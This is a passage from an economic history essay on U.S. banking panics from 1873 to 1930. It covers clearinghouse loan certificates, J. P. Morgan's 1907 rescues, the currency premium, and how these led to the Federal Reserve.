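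That is good evidence against moral hazard in 1893, but it may not hold for other panics. In 1893 the withdrawals depended largely on which banks held country deposits. In 1873 the banks that took certificates had been weaker from the start, though this alone does not show that they had counted on a rescue. The haircut and the threat of an examination may also have discouraged abuse, in which case the evidence applies only to a guarantee with these safeguards.

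### Hiding the weak banks

If certificates were not enough in a severe panic, something else must have persuaded depositors to bring their money back. Gorton and Tallman argue that the clearinghouse did this by making people judge the banks as a group. It published less information about each bank, and its members jointly guaranteed the certificates.

In normal times every member published its loans, cash and deposits each week. In a panic, depositors could have used these figures to decide which bank to run on first and, after it fell, which to run on next. The clearinghouse therefore published only the totals for all members. It withheld the individual figures for one week in 1884, almost four months in 1890–91 and more than four months in 1893. It usually kept the names of borrowers secret too, although in 1890 the newspapers printed the names of the three troubled banks and the amounts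 they received. Gorton and Tallman think the clearinghouse could be more open that year because the system as a whole was not in danger.

When rumors singled out a bank, the committee could examine it and publish a verdict without the details. In an earlier case, on November 14, 1881, the committee examined the Tradesmen's National Bank and told the press that the bank was "entirely sound and its capital unimpaired." The alarm died down. Five days later, however, the committee recorded in its private minutes that many of the bank's assets were weak and that it had made large loans to its own officers and on its own shares. The committee warned the officers that disaster would follow unless they reformed.

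The committee may have believed both statements, since a badly run bank can still have its capital. But depositors heard only the reassuring one. They had some reason to trust these verdicts, since the clearinghouse did refuse some banks, including Marine National, and its members would share the loss if a borrowing bank could not repay. In August 1893 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* criticized the secrecy of that city's clearinghouse, complaining that it would not even disclose how many certificates it had issued. Other cities published their totals, the paper wrote, and silence would only make people assume the worst.

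### What a 5 percent premium meant

With the individual figures gone, depositors could still watch the currency premium, the extra price of cash over certified checks. At a premium of 5 percent, a buyer paid $1.05 in checks for $1.00 in cash, so a $1.00 check was worth about 95.2 cents in cash. Gorton and Tallman read the premium as the market's estimate of the risk that the whole clearinghouse would fail.

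To see what this implies, suppose that risk is the only reason for the discount. Let q be the premium, p the chance that the banks fail to pay, and s the share of each check that its holder would then lose. The price of a check in cash is

1/(1 + q) = 1 − ps.

With the premium q at 5 percent, the expected loss ps is about 4.8 cents on the dollar. If holders expected to lose everything in a failure, the implied chance of failure was 4.8 percent. If they expected to lose 25 cents on the dollar, about the average shortfall at failed national banks, it was 19 percent. Gorton and Tallman put the implied chance at 80 percent at the height of a panic but do not show how they got that figure. With a 5 percent premium, it would mean holders expected to lose only about 6 cents on the dollar if the whole system failed, which seems far too little.

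People also had reasons besides risk to pay extra for cash. An employer with wages due on Saturday might pay a 5 percent premium even if he expected every check to be good within a month. In August 1893 a New York newspaper reported a "scramble for small bills." Gorton and Tallman accept that people wanted cash for its convenience, and that the premium was less closely tied to financial uncertainty in 1893 than in 1873. The premium is therefore best read as an upper limit on the loss depositors expected.

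Gorton and Tallman also use it to date the end of each severe panic:

| | 1873 | 1893 |
|---|---|---|
| Premium reached zero | October 23 | September 2 |
| Banks resumed paying cash | November 1 | September 2 |
| Individual banks' figures reappeared | December 6 | November 4 |
| Banks retired the last certificates | January 14, 1874 | November 1 |

In Gorton and Tallman's account, depositors first stopped fearing that the system would fail, then the banks resumed payment, and only then did the clearinghouse let people compare one bank with another. The evidence fits that order, both in 1893 and after the suspension of 1907. But the premium on cash could hardly have outlasted the suspension, since nobody pays extra for cash that a bank will hand over at face value. In 1893 the premium ended on the day they give for resumption, and that date is approximate because the banks never announced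 it. A falling premium could also mean simply that people expected the banks to have enough cash soon.

### Gold from abroad

By late August 1893 the banks had more cash, because the premium had made it profitable to ship gold to New York. A British pound was worth about $4.87 in gold. At a premium of 4 percent, an importer could buy that much gold in London, ship it to New York, and sell it for $5.06 in certified checks. Shipping cost him about 3 cents of the 19-cent difference. The trade took two or three weeks.

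By August 21 New York had received about $24.5 million of gold, well over the banks' $16 million reserve shortfall. The premium fell from between 4 and 5 percent on August 8 and 9 to about 1 percent by August 25. Country banks also began to send deposits back. Suspension had therefore brought in new cash from outside the banking system, which the certificates could not do.

Gorton and Tallman argue that the gold restored confidence as well as reserves, because it showed that foreigners were willing to trust American banks. That is plausible, but the figures cannot separate the effect of confidence from the effect of added reserves. The premium tended to fall in weeks when reserves rose, but Gorton and Tallman have only six weekly observations for 1893. The importers also had a simpler motive than trust, since they were earning about 3 percent in under a month.

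### Banks left outside

A bank that did not belong to the clearinghouse had no right to certificates and usually needed a member to clear its checks. In May 1893 depositors were leaving the National Bank of Deposit, a New York nonmember, and Seaboard National, the member that cleared its checks, refused to continue. The clearinghouse committee inspected the bank's assets for two hours that evening and recommended that it close, but said depositors would probably get all their money back. In August the Madison Square Bank, also a nonmember, took its books to the clearinghouse to prove it was sound. The committee made no statement, but an official who had been present said unofficially that money was missing.

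These banks may have deserved to close. *The (Dis)Advantages of Clearinghouses Before the Fed* (Jaremski 2017) shows that banks outside clearinghouses did worse more generally. It covers 7,202 banks in seven states, from New York to Minnesota, between 1880 and 1910. In cities that had a clearinghouse or gained one in that period, 35 percent of member banks closed, compared with 55 percent of nonmembers.

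Members might simply have been better banks, so Jaremski compared banks in the same places before and after a clearinghouse opened, controlling for their balance sheets and for population growth. The opening of a clearinghouse lowered a member's chance of closing in the following year by about 1 percentage point and raised a non-member's by 3.2 points.

Jaremski's explanation starts with the deposits that banks kept with one another. When a city had a clearinghouse, banks elsewhere deposited more money with the clearinghouse's members. Non-members in the city also placed an extra 1.4 percent of their assets in other banks. Jaremski thinks they mistakenly expected the clearinghouse to protect the whole city. In a panic, more money could then be withdrawn or get stuck at another bank, but only members could get certificates. Depositors also knew which banks had this protection and could run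 on the rest.

The increase in deposits between banks is well documented, but Jaremski infers the mistaken belief from it. The study counts a bank as closed when its published accounts stop, so some of the closures were probably mergers. Earlier studies covered only New York and Chicago in the panics of 1893 and 1907 and reached conflicting results. Jaremski's wider sample is stronger evidence that protecting one group of banks could make neighboring banks less safe.

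In 1893, some clearinghouses outside New York issued certificates in small denominations for the public to spend like cash. This helped where money was scarce, but it probably made the certificates subject to the 10 percent tax on private banknotes.

### Who bore the cost

In 1908 the clearinghouse's president, Alexander Gilbert, said it had issued $260 million of certificates on nine occasions and that "not a dollar" had been lost. No known record contradicts this, although in 1885 the clearinghouse cut the interest due to the banks still waiting for Metropolitan's money.

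Gilbert counted only losses on the certificates, and most people hurt by a suspension did not own any. In the summer of 1893 many New York savings banks began requiring 30 days' notice for withdrawals above $100 and 60 days' notice above $300. Country banks in Pennsylvania complained that Philadelphia's banks would neither send them currency nor promise any in case of a run. A New York employer who needed $1,000 in cash for wages in the second week of August had to pay $40 or $50 extra, while a member bank that accepted $1,000 of certificates in place of cash earned $5 a month.

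## October and November 1907: Morgan's consortium and its limits

By 1907 the institutions outside the New York Clearing House had grown too large for its members to ignore. That August, trust companies held $693 million of the $2,116 million on deposit in New York City. Trust companies were state-chartered firms that took deposits as banks did but could also buy real estate and shares, which national banks could not. They kept around 5 percent of deposits in cash, compared with 25 percent at national banks, according to Moen and Tallman's *The Panic of 1907*. In 1903 the clearinghouse had offered trust companies membership if they would hold 10 percent of deposits in cash. Most stayed out because they cleared few checks and so had little to gain from joining in ordinary times.

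The stock market depended on unsecured loans from trust companies. A broker who wanted to buy shares in the morning had nothing yet to pledge, and national banks could not legally lend without collateral. The broker therefore borrowed from a trust company, bought the shares, pledged them to a national bank for a call loan, and used that loan to repay the trust company before the end of the day. If the trust companies needed their cash for depositors, brokers could not buy the shares they needed as collateral for the call loan.

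Money was already scarce that autumn. London insurers had paid large claims after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. To protect its gold, the Bank of England then discouraged the bills Americans used each year to borrow in London until their crops arrived. Tallman (2012), in the survey *The Panic of 1907*, counts this among the conditions that let a fairly ordinary shock do so much damage.

### The Heinze and Morse banks

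On October 16 two speculators, F. Augustus Heinze and Charles W. Morse, failed to corner the shares of United Copper. They had tried to buy so many that other traders would have to pay whatever price they asked. Depositors ran on the banks the two men controlled. Heinze's bank, Mercantile National, was a member of the clearinghouse and asked it for help, and by October 19 two of Morse's banks, also members, had done the same.

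The clearinghouse agreed, on condition that Heinze and Morse give up all their banking interests in the city. It sounded reluctant at first, with a representative saying publicly that it would not pay off Mercantile's depositors and that its aid was temporary. On October 21, after detailed examinations, it announced that the banks were solvent. It arranged loans for them, and the runs stopped. The lenders later exchanged the loans for certificates, as the nine lenders had done in 1890.

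The examinations mattered because the committee could have learned very little from the banks' published accounts. Moen and Rodgers (2022), in *How J. P. Morgan Picked the Winners and Losers*, compared the August figures of five Heinze and Morse banks with those of seven other members of similar size. The troubled banks had slightly less cash (13 percent of assets, against 15) but more equity (23 percent, against 17).

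The clearinghouse did not give this help to the group's banks that were not members. Mercantile had been clearing checks for one of them, the Hamilton Bank. The clearinghouse ordered Mercantile to stop, and the Hamilton Bank failed on October 24.

### Knickerbocker Trust

Knickerbocker Trust had $48.8 million in deposits, and its president, Charles Barney, was a business associate of Morse. Nobody has proved that Barney took part in the copper scheme, but the connection started a run on October 18. The National Bank of Commerce, which cleared Knickerbocker's checks, lent the trust money to pay depositors.

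On Sunday, October 20, Barney went to the home of J. P. Morgan, who ran the country's leading investment bank and held no public office. Morgan refused to see him. The next day, an officer of the National Bank of Commerce and one from Knickerbocker asked the clearinghouse for a loan. It refused because it was keeping its resources for its members. For years, they had held larger reserves than Knickerbocker, and they had promised to share one another's losses, a commitment Knickerbocker had not made.

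The National Bank of Commerce then announced that it would no longer clear for Knickerbocker. If the trust company closed, the bank would have no priority over ordinary depositors in recovering what it was owed. On October 22 the bank had to pay $7 million at the clearinghouse, and people assumed that most of this was for Knickerbocker's checks. The decision to stop clearing was prudent for a single creditor, but it made the run much worse.

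Morgan had asked Benjamin Strong, a vice president of Bankers Trust, to examine Knickerbocker's books, but Strong could not reach a conclusion in the time available. A committee of Knickerbocker's own directors reported that it was solvent, but Morgan refused to help. On October 22 depositors withdrew about $8 million, and Knickerbocker closed.

Sprague thought the clearinghouse would have helped Knickerbocker if it had been a member. Elmus Wicker, a later historian of these panics, called the failure to help it a mistake and the likely reason the panic became so severe. Moen and Rodgers go further and speculate that a rescue might have prevented the panic. They point out that Knickerbocker reopened, solvent, in March 1908. But its owners first had to raise $2.4 million in new capital, so the reopening does not prove that it was solvent in October.

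A comparison with Chicago better supports the view that clearinghouse membership mattered. Trust companies there belonged to the city's clearinghouse, and Moen and Tallman found in earlier work that these companies stayed relatively stable through the panic.

### Trust Company of America and Lincoln Trust

Depositors now ran on other trust companies, above all the Trust Company of America and Lincoln Trust. Oakleigh Thorne, president of the Trust Company of America, also had ties to Lincoln, and he asked Morgan for help. Strong's team spent only four hours examining the Trust Company of America's books and somewhat longer on Lincoln's. Morgan consulted George Baker of First National Bank and James Stillman of National City Bank, and agreed on October 23 to help.

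The cash came from members of the clearinghouse, which had turned Knickerbocker away two days earlier. By then the members could see that the runs would reach them too. Trust companies kept about $100 million on deposit at banks, mainly the national banks of New York, and withdrew more than $30 million of it between August and December. The trust companies were also calling in loans and selling railroad bonds. Banks in the interior, alarmed by the news from New York, withdrew their deposits from the city.

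Morgan raised most of his emergency money through syndicates, temporary groups of investors who each promised a fixed sum toward a single loan or bond issue. Moen and Rodgers (2026) compare the syndicate with the loan certificate, which also spread risk across a group but drew only on the banks of one city. A syndicate could include trust companies, rich individuals and foreign bankers as well. But Morgan had to persuade its members one by one, because he had no rule like the one requiring clearinghouse members to accept certificates.

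The aid kept the Trust Company of America open, but its depositors went on withdrawing money for two more weeks.

### The stock exchange

The interest rate on call loans rose from 9.5 percent to 70 percent on October 22, the day Knickerbocker closed, and reached 100 percent two days later. These were annual rates on overnight loans, so a broker who borrowed $100,000 at 100 percent paid about $274 for the night, compared with $26 at 9.5 percent. Brokers could survive that for a while, but at times nobody would lend at all. That was the greater danger, because brokers who couldn't borrow would have to sell shares into a falling market.

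On October 24 the exchange appealed for help. Morgan collected promises of $25 million from large banks and companies and had the cash delivered to the "money post," the place on the trading floor where brokers borrowed. He raised another $10 million the next day. Lenders auctioned the money to brokers at rates of up to 60 percent. Morgan did not set up a committee to study the exchange's finances. He had little need for one, since he could not sell securities without a working exchange.

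The exchange stayed open, whereas in 1873 it had closed. Keeping it open was probably the most valuable thing Morgan did, though he had help. John D. Rockefeller also offered money on October 24, and the US Treasury deposited $25 million in member banks of the clearinghouse. Those banks were among the main contributors to Morgan's syndicates, so part of the cash that reached the brokers may have come from the government. The banks still had to repay the Treasury if a broker defaulted, so they bore the risk even on loans funded by government deposits.

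### Why the certificates came late

The clearinghouse did not authorize loan certificates until October 26, five days after it turned Knickerbocker away. In 1884 and 1890 it had acted on the day a large member failed to settle. Sprague considered the delay its most serious error in 1907. With certificates, a national bank could have taken over a trust company's loans to brokers without losing cash at the next day's settlement. Tallman calls the money pools "inefficient and clumsy" by comparison, and Wicker argues that certificates would have provided the credit the brokers needed. On this view, Morgan was partly making up for the clearinghouse's delay.

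The clearinghouse's members had reasons to delay issuing certificates. Their own troubled banks were safe by October 21, and they could not pass certificates to a trust company or its depositors. Clearinghouse representatives said that the trust companies should solve their problem together. A committee of bank presidents ran the clearinghouse and took turns as chair, so nobody there had the standing to overrule this view. The Treasury was also supplying cash that week, but by October 25 it had used up nearly all the money it could spare, and the clearinghouse issued certificates the next day.

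A less charitable explanation is that the members stood to gain from the trust companies' trouble. The economist Glen Donaldson, whose research Tallman cites, examined whether the big banks used their control of cash for their own benefit. The big banks did end up with many of the trust companies' deposits and loans, which is a reason for suspicion, but they would probably have gained this business whatever their motives.

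New York's clearinghouse members took out $101 million of certificates, the largest issue yet and almost two and a half times as much as in 1893, and paid 6 percent interest on them. They pledged loans and securities as before, and at the usual haircut of 25 percent they needed about $135 million of collateral. Members that had suffered runs took some of the certificates, and the big banks that held the country banks' deposits took many of the rest.

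In *Liquidity Creation without a Lender of Last Resort*, Tallman and Moen argue that these large banks took more certificates than they needed themselves. They describe the certificates as bridge loans, which let the banks keep lending until gold arrived from abroad. If so, the large banks behaved more like a central bank in 1907 than they had in 1893. Consistent with this account, loans by clearinghouse banks rose during the panic, though they had fallen in 1873 and 1893. But the banks with the most country deposits also faced the largest withdrawals, so it is hard to say how much of their borrowing was meant to help the market.

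On the same day the members restricted cash payments. Trust companies never formally did so, but they paid many depositors with certified checks that were payable only through the clearinghouse. Clearinghouses in other cities again printed small notes for the public. Sprague estimated that the country's clearinghouses issued $250 million of emergency paper for ordinary depositors and $208 million for large institutions.

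### New York City and Moore & Schley

New York City asked for help next. It had failed to sell bonds that summer, and by late October it was in danger of missing its payroll. On October 28 Morgan agreed to arrange a loan of $30 million. First National and National City backed the city's new notes with clearinghouse certificates. The city could then pay by check, and the two banks could settle those checks with other clearinghouse members without giving up cash. Morgan had used certificates to help a borrower outside the clearinghouse, but only through banks that belonged to it.

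A week later the brokerage firm Moore & Schley was close to failure. It had run out of good railroad securities to pledge and had borrowed heavily against shares in industrial companies, including the Tennessee Coal and Iron Company. On November 4 its lenders demanded more collateral. If they had seized and sold the shares, the price would have collapsed, and other brokers might have failed as well.

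Morgan's solution required little cash. U.S. Steel, which he had organized in 1901, would buy Tennessee Coal and Iron, and Moore & Schley would exchange its shares in that company for stronger securities. The lenders could then leave their loans in place. The committee Morgan appointed did not have time to review the brokerage properly, and U.S. Steel's own finance committee advised against the purchase. Morgan overruled it. President Theodore Roosevelt let the deal go ahead, and Moore & Schley survived. Moen and Rodgers value the rescue at $25 million.

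The swap protected the brokerage's creditors, but it gave a company close to Morgan control of a competitor during a panic. Moen and Rodgers note in *Bailouts* (2025) that much of the public thought bankers used such rescues to enrich themselves. Nobody can show that other brokers would have failed without the deal, so the suspicion is hard to dismiss or confirm.

### The trust companies' own pool

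Morgan had urged the trust companies for weeks to protect one another as the banks did. In early November he gave their presidents an ultimatum, and they promised $20 million to save the Trust Company of America and Lincoln Trust. According to Moen and Rodgers in *Financial History* (2026), the trust companies raised only $14 million. Morgan assembled a group of banks to supply the other $6 million, but four of them temporarily backed out. His firm had to contribute about half a million dollars. The loan took almost a year to repay, whereas borrowers repaid most of his crisis loans within 90 days. Tallman's timeline puts the trust companies' support at $25 million, but the lower figure is more convincing because Moen and Rodgers worked from Morgan's syndicate records.

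To explain why the trust companies held back, Bruner and Carr (*Financial History*, 2023) start from the economist Mancur Olson's argument that large and varied groups find it hard to act together. Some trust companies served corporations, while others took deposits from families. A trust company's line of business explained its deposit losses better than its ties to Morgan did. A firm with steady corporate customers therefore had less to fear from the run and less reason to pay toward a rescue.

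Free riding carried less risk for members of Morgan's consortium than for clearinghouse members. The clearinghouse could expel a bank, as it had expelled the Chemical Bank in 1860. A trust company that refused to contribute, or a bank that withdrew from the syndicate, risked only Morgan's displeasure. That mattered to anyone who hoped to join his future bond issues, but it was not enough to raise the full $20 million. Even that sum would have covered only about 8 percent of the deposits that New York's trust companies lost that autumn.

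### How Morgan chose

Morgan's firm kept records of its syndicates, and Moen and Rodgers used them to study why Morgan helped some applicants and not others. They compared the findings of the hurried reviews to his earlier dealings with the same people.

| Applicant | Review during the panic | Earlier dealings | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knickerbocker Trust | Strong unsure; its own directors found it solvent | A large loss | Refused |
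| Trust Company of America and Lincoln Trust | Brief for the first, longer for the second | Thorne had helped with an important railroad purchase | Agreed |
| Stock exchange | None | Morgan's business depended on it | Agreed |
| New York City | None | Two profitable bond issues | Agreed |
| Moore & Schley | Too little time; U.S. Steel's finance committee opposed the purchase | Profitable bond issues | Agreed |

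Morgan's loss involving Knickerbocker came from a salmon-canning venture. In 1901 Barney organized a syndicate to finance Pacific Packing & Navigation, which was meant to combine the Pacific coast's canneries into a monopoly. His circular said he expected the Alaska Packers Association to join. After Morgan and others had committed their money, Barney revealed that it would not. Alaska Packers started a price war, and the new company was bankrupt by 1903. Morgan lost $217,184 of the $500,000 he invested.

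This was a small sum for Morgan. Between 1901 and 1906 his firm earned an estimated $25 million from syndicates, and only ten of almost 200 lost money between 1901 and 1907. But he had reason to feel that Barney had misled him. Morgan judged the borrower before the collateral, which was mainly what Bagehot's lender looked at. In 1912 he told a congressional committee that a man he did not trust "could not get money from me on all the bonds in Christendom."

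Moen and Rodgers conclude that Morgan's experience with each applicant mattered more than the reviews. The pattern fits every case, but there are few cases and only one refusal, that of Knickerbocker, which was also the first to ask. By the time Thorne asked for help, Morgan had seen what happened when a large trust company closed, and this alone could explain why he changed course. Thorne also had ties to Morse, so Morgan did not refuse everyone connected to Morse. Moen and Rodgers also link Morse to Morgan's largest syndicate loss, $261,304 on a railroad that competed with Morse's steamships. That link is weaker, because Morgan's own firm led the syndicate.

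They add a later case from December 1907, when the Canada Southern railroad could not refinance $14 million of bonds that were about to fall due. The railroad was leased to the New York Central, a profitable client of Morgan's since 1879, and Morgan agreed to take up any bonds whose owners wanted their money back. This fits their account too, though the railroad may simply have been a sound borrower.

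If Moen and Rodgers are right, this way of choosing had an advantage, because a lender with one night to decide can learn more from ten years of dealings than from four hours with the books. But it left out anyone Morgan did not know or had reason to dislike, however sound they were. Moen and Rodgers suggest that a different banker, such as Jacob Schiff of Kuhn Loeb, might have saved Knickerbocker.

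### What bond prices can show

Moen and Rodgers also asked whether investors expected Morgan to look after his own clients. They tracked the yields on 22 railroad bonds each week from July 1907 to April 1908. A bond's yield is its return at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. Morgan's firm had brought 11 of the bonds to market, and other bankers the rest. Moen and Rodgers separated safer bonds from riskier ones and allowed for changes in call loan rates and in the yield on British government bonds. They then measured how much yields rose in the three months after November 8, by which time Morgan and the others had announced their rescues.

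The quantity of interest is the difference between two changes:

(change in yield on Morgan's bonds) − (change in yield on other bankers' bonds).

For the riskier bonds, the difference was 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.20 percentage points. A 0.2-point change in yield changes the price of a very long bond yielding 5 percent by about 4 percent. For the safer bonds, the difference was only 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04 points. When Moen and Rodgers combined both bankers' bonds in a single calculation, they found an effect of −0.15 points on the riskier bonds and no clear effect on the safer ones.

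Investors treated Morgan's weaker railroads more gently. They may have expected him to rescue these railroads. They may also have thought that railroads with his partners on their boards would manage better in a bad year, and Moen and Rodgers accept that they cannot separate these explanations. The evidence is thin, because each group had at most five or six riskier bonds and the single calculation is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The test concerns Morgan's clients and cannot show that he shortened the panic, since yields rose on both groups of bonds.

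### Did Morgan stop the panic?

Moen and Rodgers estimate that Morgan organized about $96 million of emergency lending. They set it beside the other sources of relief, using Sprague's figures for the whole country:

| Source of relief | Amount | Did it add cash? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse certificates and notes | $458 million | No |
| Morgan's rescues | $96 million | No |
| Gold | $90 million | Yes |
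| Government deposits | $73 million | Yes |
| New banknotes | $52 million | Yes |
| Silver | $5 million | Yes |

The total for Morgan includes the two stock exchange pools ($35 million), New York City ($30 million), Moore & Schley ($25 million) and the banks' $6 million share of the trust company loan. It leaves out the $14 million from the trust companies themselves. It also overlaps with the certificates, which Morgan used for the city and Moore & Schley, so adding the rows together would count some of the money twice.

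Morgan put up almost none of the $96 million himself, but got other people to pay. His books record direct pledges of only $1 million to the Trust Company of America and $512,500 to the later trust company loan, although newspapers reported that he had contributed $50 million.

Morgan's firm lost $21.5 million in 1907, which wiped out most of its earnings from the previous three years. Moen and Rodgers cannot trace the loss to the rescues, and it may simply reflect lower prices for the securities the firm held.

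Estimates of the Treasury's help vary with the dates and deposits they include. Tallman puts it at more than $40 million. Bruner and Carr put it at $54 million to $64 million, of which at most $34 million went to seven large New York banks. They argue that Morgan targeted his money more precisely, sending it to firms about to fail, whereas Treasury Secretary George Cortelyou gave it to banks across the country and relied on them to lend it on. Moen and Rodgers add that Morgan may have mattered more than one would expect from his $96 million, because he acted early.

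The timing supports a limited version of this claim. Morgan's first pool kept the exchange open on October 24, before there were any certificates. But two days later the banks restricted cash payments, which they would hardly have done if the panic had been over. Call loan rates stayed near 50 percent for about a week, and the worst runs on trust companies continued until early November. People kept hoarding cash, and the currency premium lasted into December. Morgan gave the banks some time but could not supply the cash the public wanted.

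Much of that cash came from abroad. As in 1893, the premium made it profitable to ship gold to New York, and Moen and Tallman think the gold was instrumental in the recovery. Cheap railroad bonds may have drawn in more. Tallman reports Rodgers and Wilson's suggestion that European investors bought bonds in New York that also traded in London, because forced selling had lowered New York prices. A later version of that work, *Systemic Risk, Missing Gold Flows* (Rodgers and Wilson 2011), examines how the structure of the American financial system kept the suspension from doing wider damage.

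Morgan also tried to bring in gold. *Before the Fed* (Moen and Rodgers 2025) counts sixteen actions he took as a lender of last resort in 1907, eleven at home and five abroad. Two of the five were meant to protect his own firm's position. The other three were attempts to draw gold from Paris to help London, New York and Toronto, and some failed. In particular, the Bank of France would not lend gold to a private American syndicate.

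In late November, however, the Bank of France began using American gold coins from its vaults to buy bills drawn on American cotton. This supplied gold to New York through ordinary trade. Morgan had failed to get such help as a loan, and New York needed a foreign central bank to provide it on terms the bank would accept.

### The damage that remained

Fewer than 75 banks and trust companies across the country suspended, compared with more than 500 in 1893. But 13 of them were in New York, where only three institutions had failed in 1893. Deposits also moved away from the trust companies, which recovered much more slowly than the banks.

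| Deposits in New York City | August 1907 | December 1907 | November 1908 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust companies | $693 million | $438 million | $724 million |
| National banks | $1,052 million | $1,121 million | $1,546 million |
| State banks | $372 million | $333 million | $437 million |

The trust companies lost $255 million, over 36 percent of their deposits, in four months. They had started with roughly $35 million in their vaults, so they had to raise most of the money by other means, such as calling in loans, selling securities and borrowing. The national banks gained deposits and took over some of the trust companies' loans, which reduced but did not eliminate the harm to borrowers.

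Industrial output fell by 17 percent in 1908. Real gross national product, the country's total output adjusted for inflation, fell by about 12 percent from its peak, roughly as much as after 1893. The economy then recovered in little more than a year. A recession had begun before the panic, so the panic caused only part of these declines.

Frydman, Hilt and Zhou (2015) came closer to measuring that harm by studying companies with ties to particular trust companies. According to Moen and Rodgers' summary, firms tied to the trust companies that suffered most in the panic later paid more to borrow, earned lower profits and invested less. A recession would have hurt other firms too, so the pattern suggests that the runs themselves did lasting damage. Morgan's loans kept some trust companies open, but a trust company paying out its deposits had little left to lend.

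## 1908 to 1933: why bankers accepted a public lender

Before 1907, New York's leading bankers showed little interest in a central bank. The country had tried two, and neither lasted more than 20 years, according to *Origins of the Federal Reserve System*. When the banker Paul Warburg wrote a paper in 1903 proposing something similar, his senior partner, Jacob Schiff, warned him that circulating it could hurt his standing. James Stillman of National City Bank read it and asked Warburg why he couldn't leave things alone. In the middle of the 1907 panic, Stillman asked him for the paper.

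### What changed in New York

Moen and Tallman (1999) argue in *Why Didn't the United States Establish a Central Bank* that Stillman and others changed their minds about a public lender because the panic of 1907 began outside the clearinghouse. Earlier panics had mostly struck members, whose books the clearinghouse committee could examine. Panics also hurt competitors that held too little cash, and Stillman had expected to gain from the next one. In February 1907 he told his vice president, Frank Vanderlip, to keep the bank extremely liquid. If it could still help customers after trust companies had suspended, he wrote, "we will have all the business we want for many years."

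By 1907 the trust companies had become too large to punish safely. Their assets in New York City came to $1.2 billion, compared with $1.36 billion at the national banks, so a run on them endangered the whole banking system. After the panic the national banks sought a state law to make trust companies hold more cash, and when that failed, they were left with federal law. In November 1910 a group of New York bankers met Senator Nelson Aldrich on Jekyll Island, Georgia, and drafted a plan for a central reserve institution that all banks and trust companies would have to join.

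In Chicago, where trust companies were clearinghouse members, bankers kept asking for wider clearinghouses instead of a central bank. This supports Moen and Tallman's explanation, although Chicago is only one city. Much of their evidence about New York comes from the memoirs of Warburg and Vanderlip, who were campaigning for reform. Vanderlip recalled that many of the oldest bankers still opposed reform after the panic. Rockoff (2013) recounts in *O.M.W. Sprague (the Man who "Wrote the Book" on Financial Crises)* that even Sprague preferred more limited changes until the Federal Reserve was a settled fact.

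### The Pujo hearings

Many people outside banking objected to the men who ran the rescues. In 1912 and 1913 a House subcommittee led by Arsène Pujo of Louisiana investigated whether a few New York firms controlled the country's credit. Its counsel, Samuel Untermyer, questioned J. P. Morgan and George Baker, who had helped Morgan decide whom to save in 1907. Baker testified that the concentration of credit had gone about far enough. He thought it would be very bad in the wrong hands, though harmless in good ones.

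The committee reported that Morgan's partners and the directors of four allied banks and trust companies together held 341 directorships in 112 corporations. These ties meant that a firm in trouble might have to ask its competitors' directors for help, though they did not prove a conspiracy. U.S. Steel's purchase of Tennessee Coal and Iron had shown that such help could involve selling a company to a competitor.

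Bankers came to support a public lender because they wanted to bring risky outsiders under control, while their critics supported one to take control away from the bankers. The Federal Reserve Act of December 1913 created regional Reserve Banks and a supervising board in Washington. National banks had to join the system, but state banks and trust companies could stay out, so the gap that had worried New York bankers in 1907 remained.

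### Emergency currency

Congress had already passed a stopgap, the Aldrich–Vreeland Act of May 1908, which let national banks form associations to obtain emergency notes. As with clearinghouse certificates, a bank received less in notes than its collateral was worth, and the members shared any losses. Unlike New York's certificates, the notes were national banknotes backed by the federal government, so a bank could pay them out to depositors. The act taxed the notes at a rate that rose each month, to encourage banks to retire them.

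Banks used the law in one crisis, the outbreak of war in Europe in the summer of 1914, when foreigners sold American securities and withdrew gold. The Treasury issued about $386 million of the notes, and the banks kept paying cash. The New York Stock Exchange also helped by closing for more than four months, which made it much harder for foreigners to sell.

The Reserve Banks opened that November. The emergency law expired in mid-1915, and its lessons were largely lost. According to *The Federal Reserve System and World War I*, the Federal Reserve Act barely refers to the earlier panics and leaves the system's role in a crisis ambiguous.

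### The Bank of United States

Private rescues continued after 1914. During the stock market crash of October 1929, Morgan's old firm organized another pool to support the market. The pool did not stop the selling, and its organizers gave up by the second week (Friedman and Schwartz, 1965, *The Course of Money, Income, Prices, Velocity, and Interest Rates*). New York's banks had more success when they took over loans to brokers that other lenders were calling in. Reserves from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) helped them do this.

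The Bank of United States was a harder case a year later. It was an ordinary commercial bank in New York with more than $200 million in deposits, though its name led many immigrants to think it was official. It had lent heavily on second and third mortgages, and its affiliate, the Bankus Corporation, had lent against the bank's own shares. In November 1930, 256 banks failed across the country, many of them in farming states, and depositors in New York grew nervous.

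Joseph Broderick, the state superintendent of banks, spent two and a half months trying to arrange a merger. The final plan, from George Harrison, the head of the New York Fed, would have combined the bank with three others. The clearinghouse banks were to put in $30 million of new capital, but they withdrew at the last moment.

Broderick waited for hours outside the bankers' meeting before they let him in. He warned them that closing the bank would bankrupt many of the small merchants who borrowed from it and bring down at least ten other banks. Jackson Reynolds, the president of the clearinghouse, told him the effect would be only "local." On December 11 Broderick closed the bank, the largest American commercial bank by deposits to have failed up to then.

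Benjamin Anderson, a banker and economist of the time, gives a version kinder to the big banks in *The Crash of the Bank of United States*. He writes that the merger collapsed once the other three banks had inspected the assets. The clearinghouse banks then offered to guarantee a new management against loss, but the man who was to lead it looked at the mortgages and declined. Anderson was defending his own profession. Broderick had good reason to insist that the bank was solvent, because he told his story at a trial where prosecutors accused him of closing it too late. (The jury acquitted him.) Both men say the real estate loans put the bankers off, and Broderick thought this was because none of the big banks knew that business.

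The liquidators paid 83.5 percent of what the bank owed, compared with about 75 percent for a typical failed national bank. Friedman and Schwartz conclude that any permanent losses at the time of closing could not have been great, since the liquidators had to sell in the worst years of the Depression. Still, the shortfall of 16.5 percent on $200 million was $33 million, slightly more than the new capital in Harrison's plan. At liquidation prices, the clearinghouse banks would have lost everything they put in. Their refusal was defensible if they considered only this investment, but they left out what the failure might do to other banks.

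Some historians have suspected antisemitism, because many of the bank's customers were Jewish. An article in *Financial History* (2026) reports no sound evidence for this. Leading Jewish financiers also disapproved of the bank's practices, and the New York banks were ready to support Manufacturers Trust, which had Jewish owners.

The clearinghouse banks did try to limit the damage. They immediately admitted two of the banks from the failed merger as members, and both survived their runs. They also offered to lend the closed bank's depositors up to half their balances.

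### The National Credit Corporation

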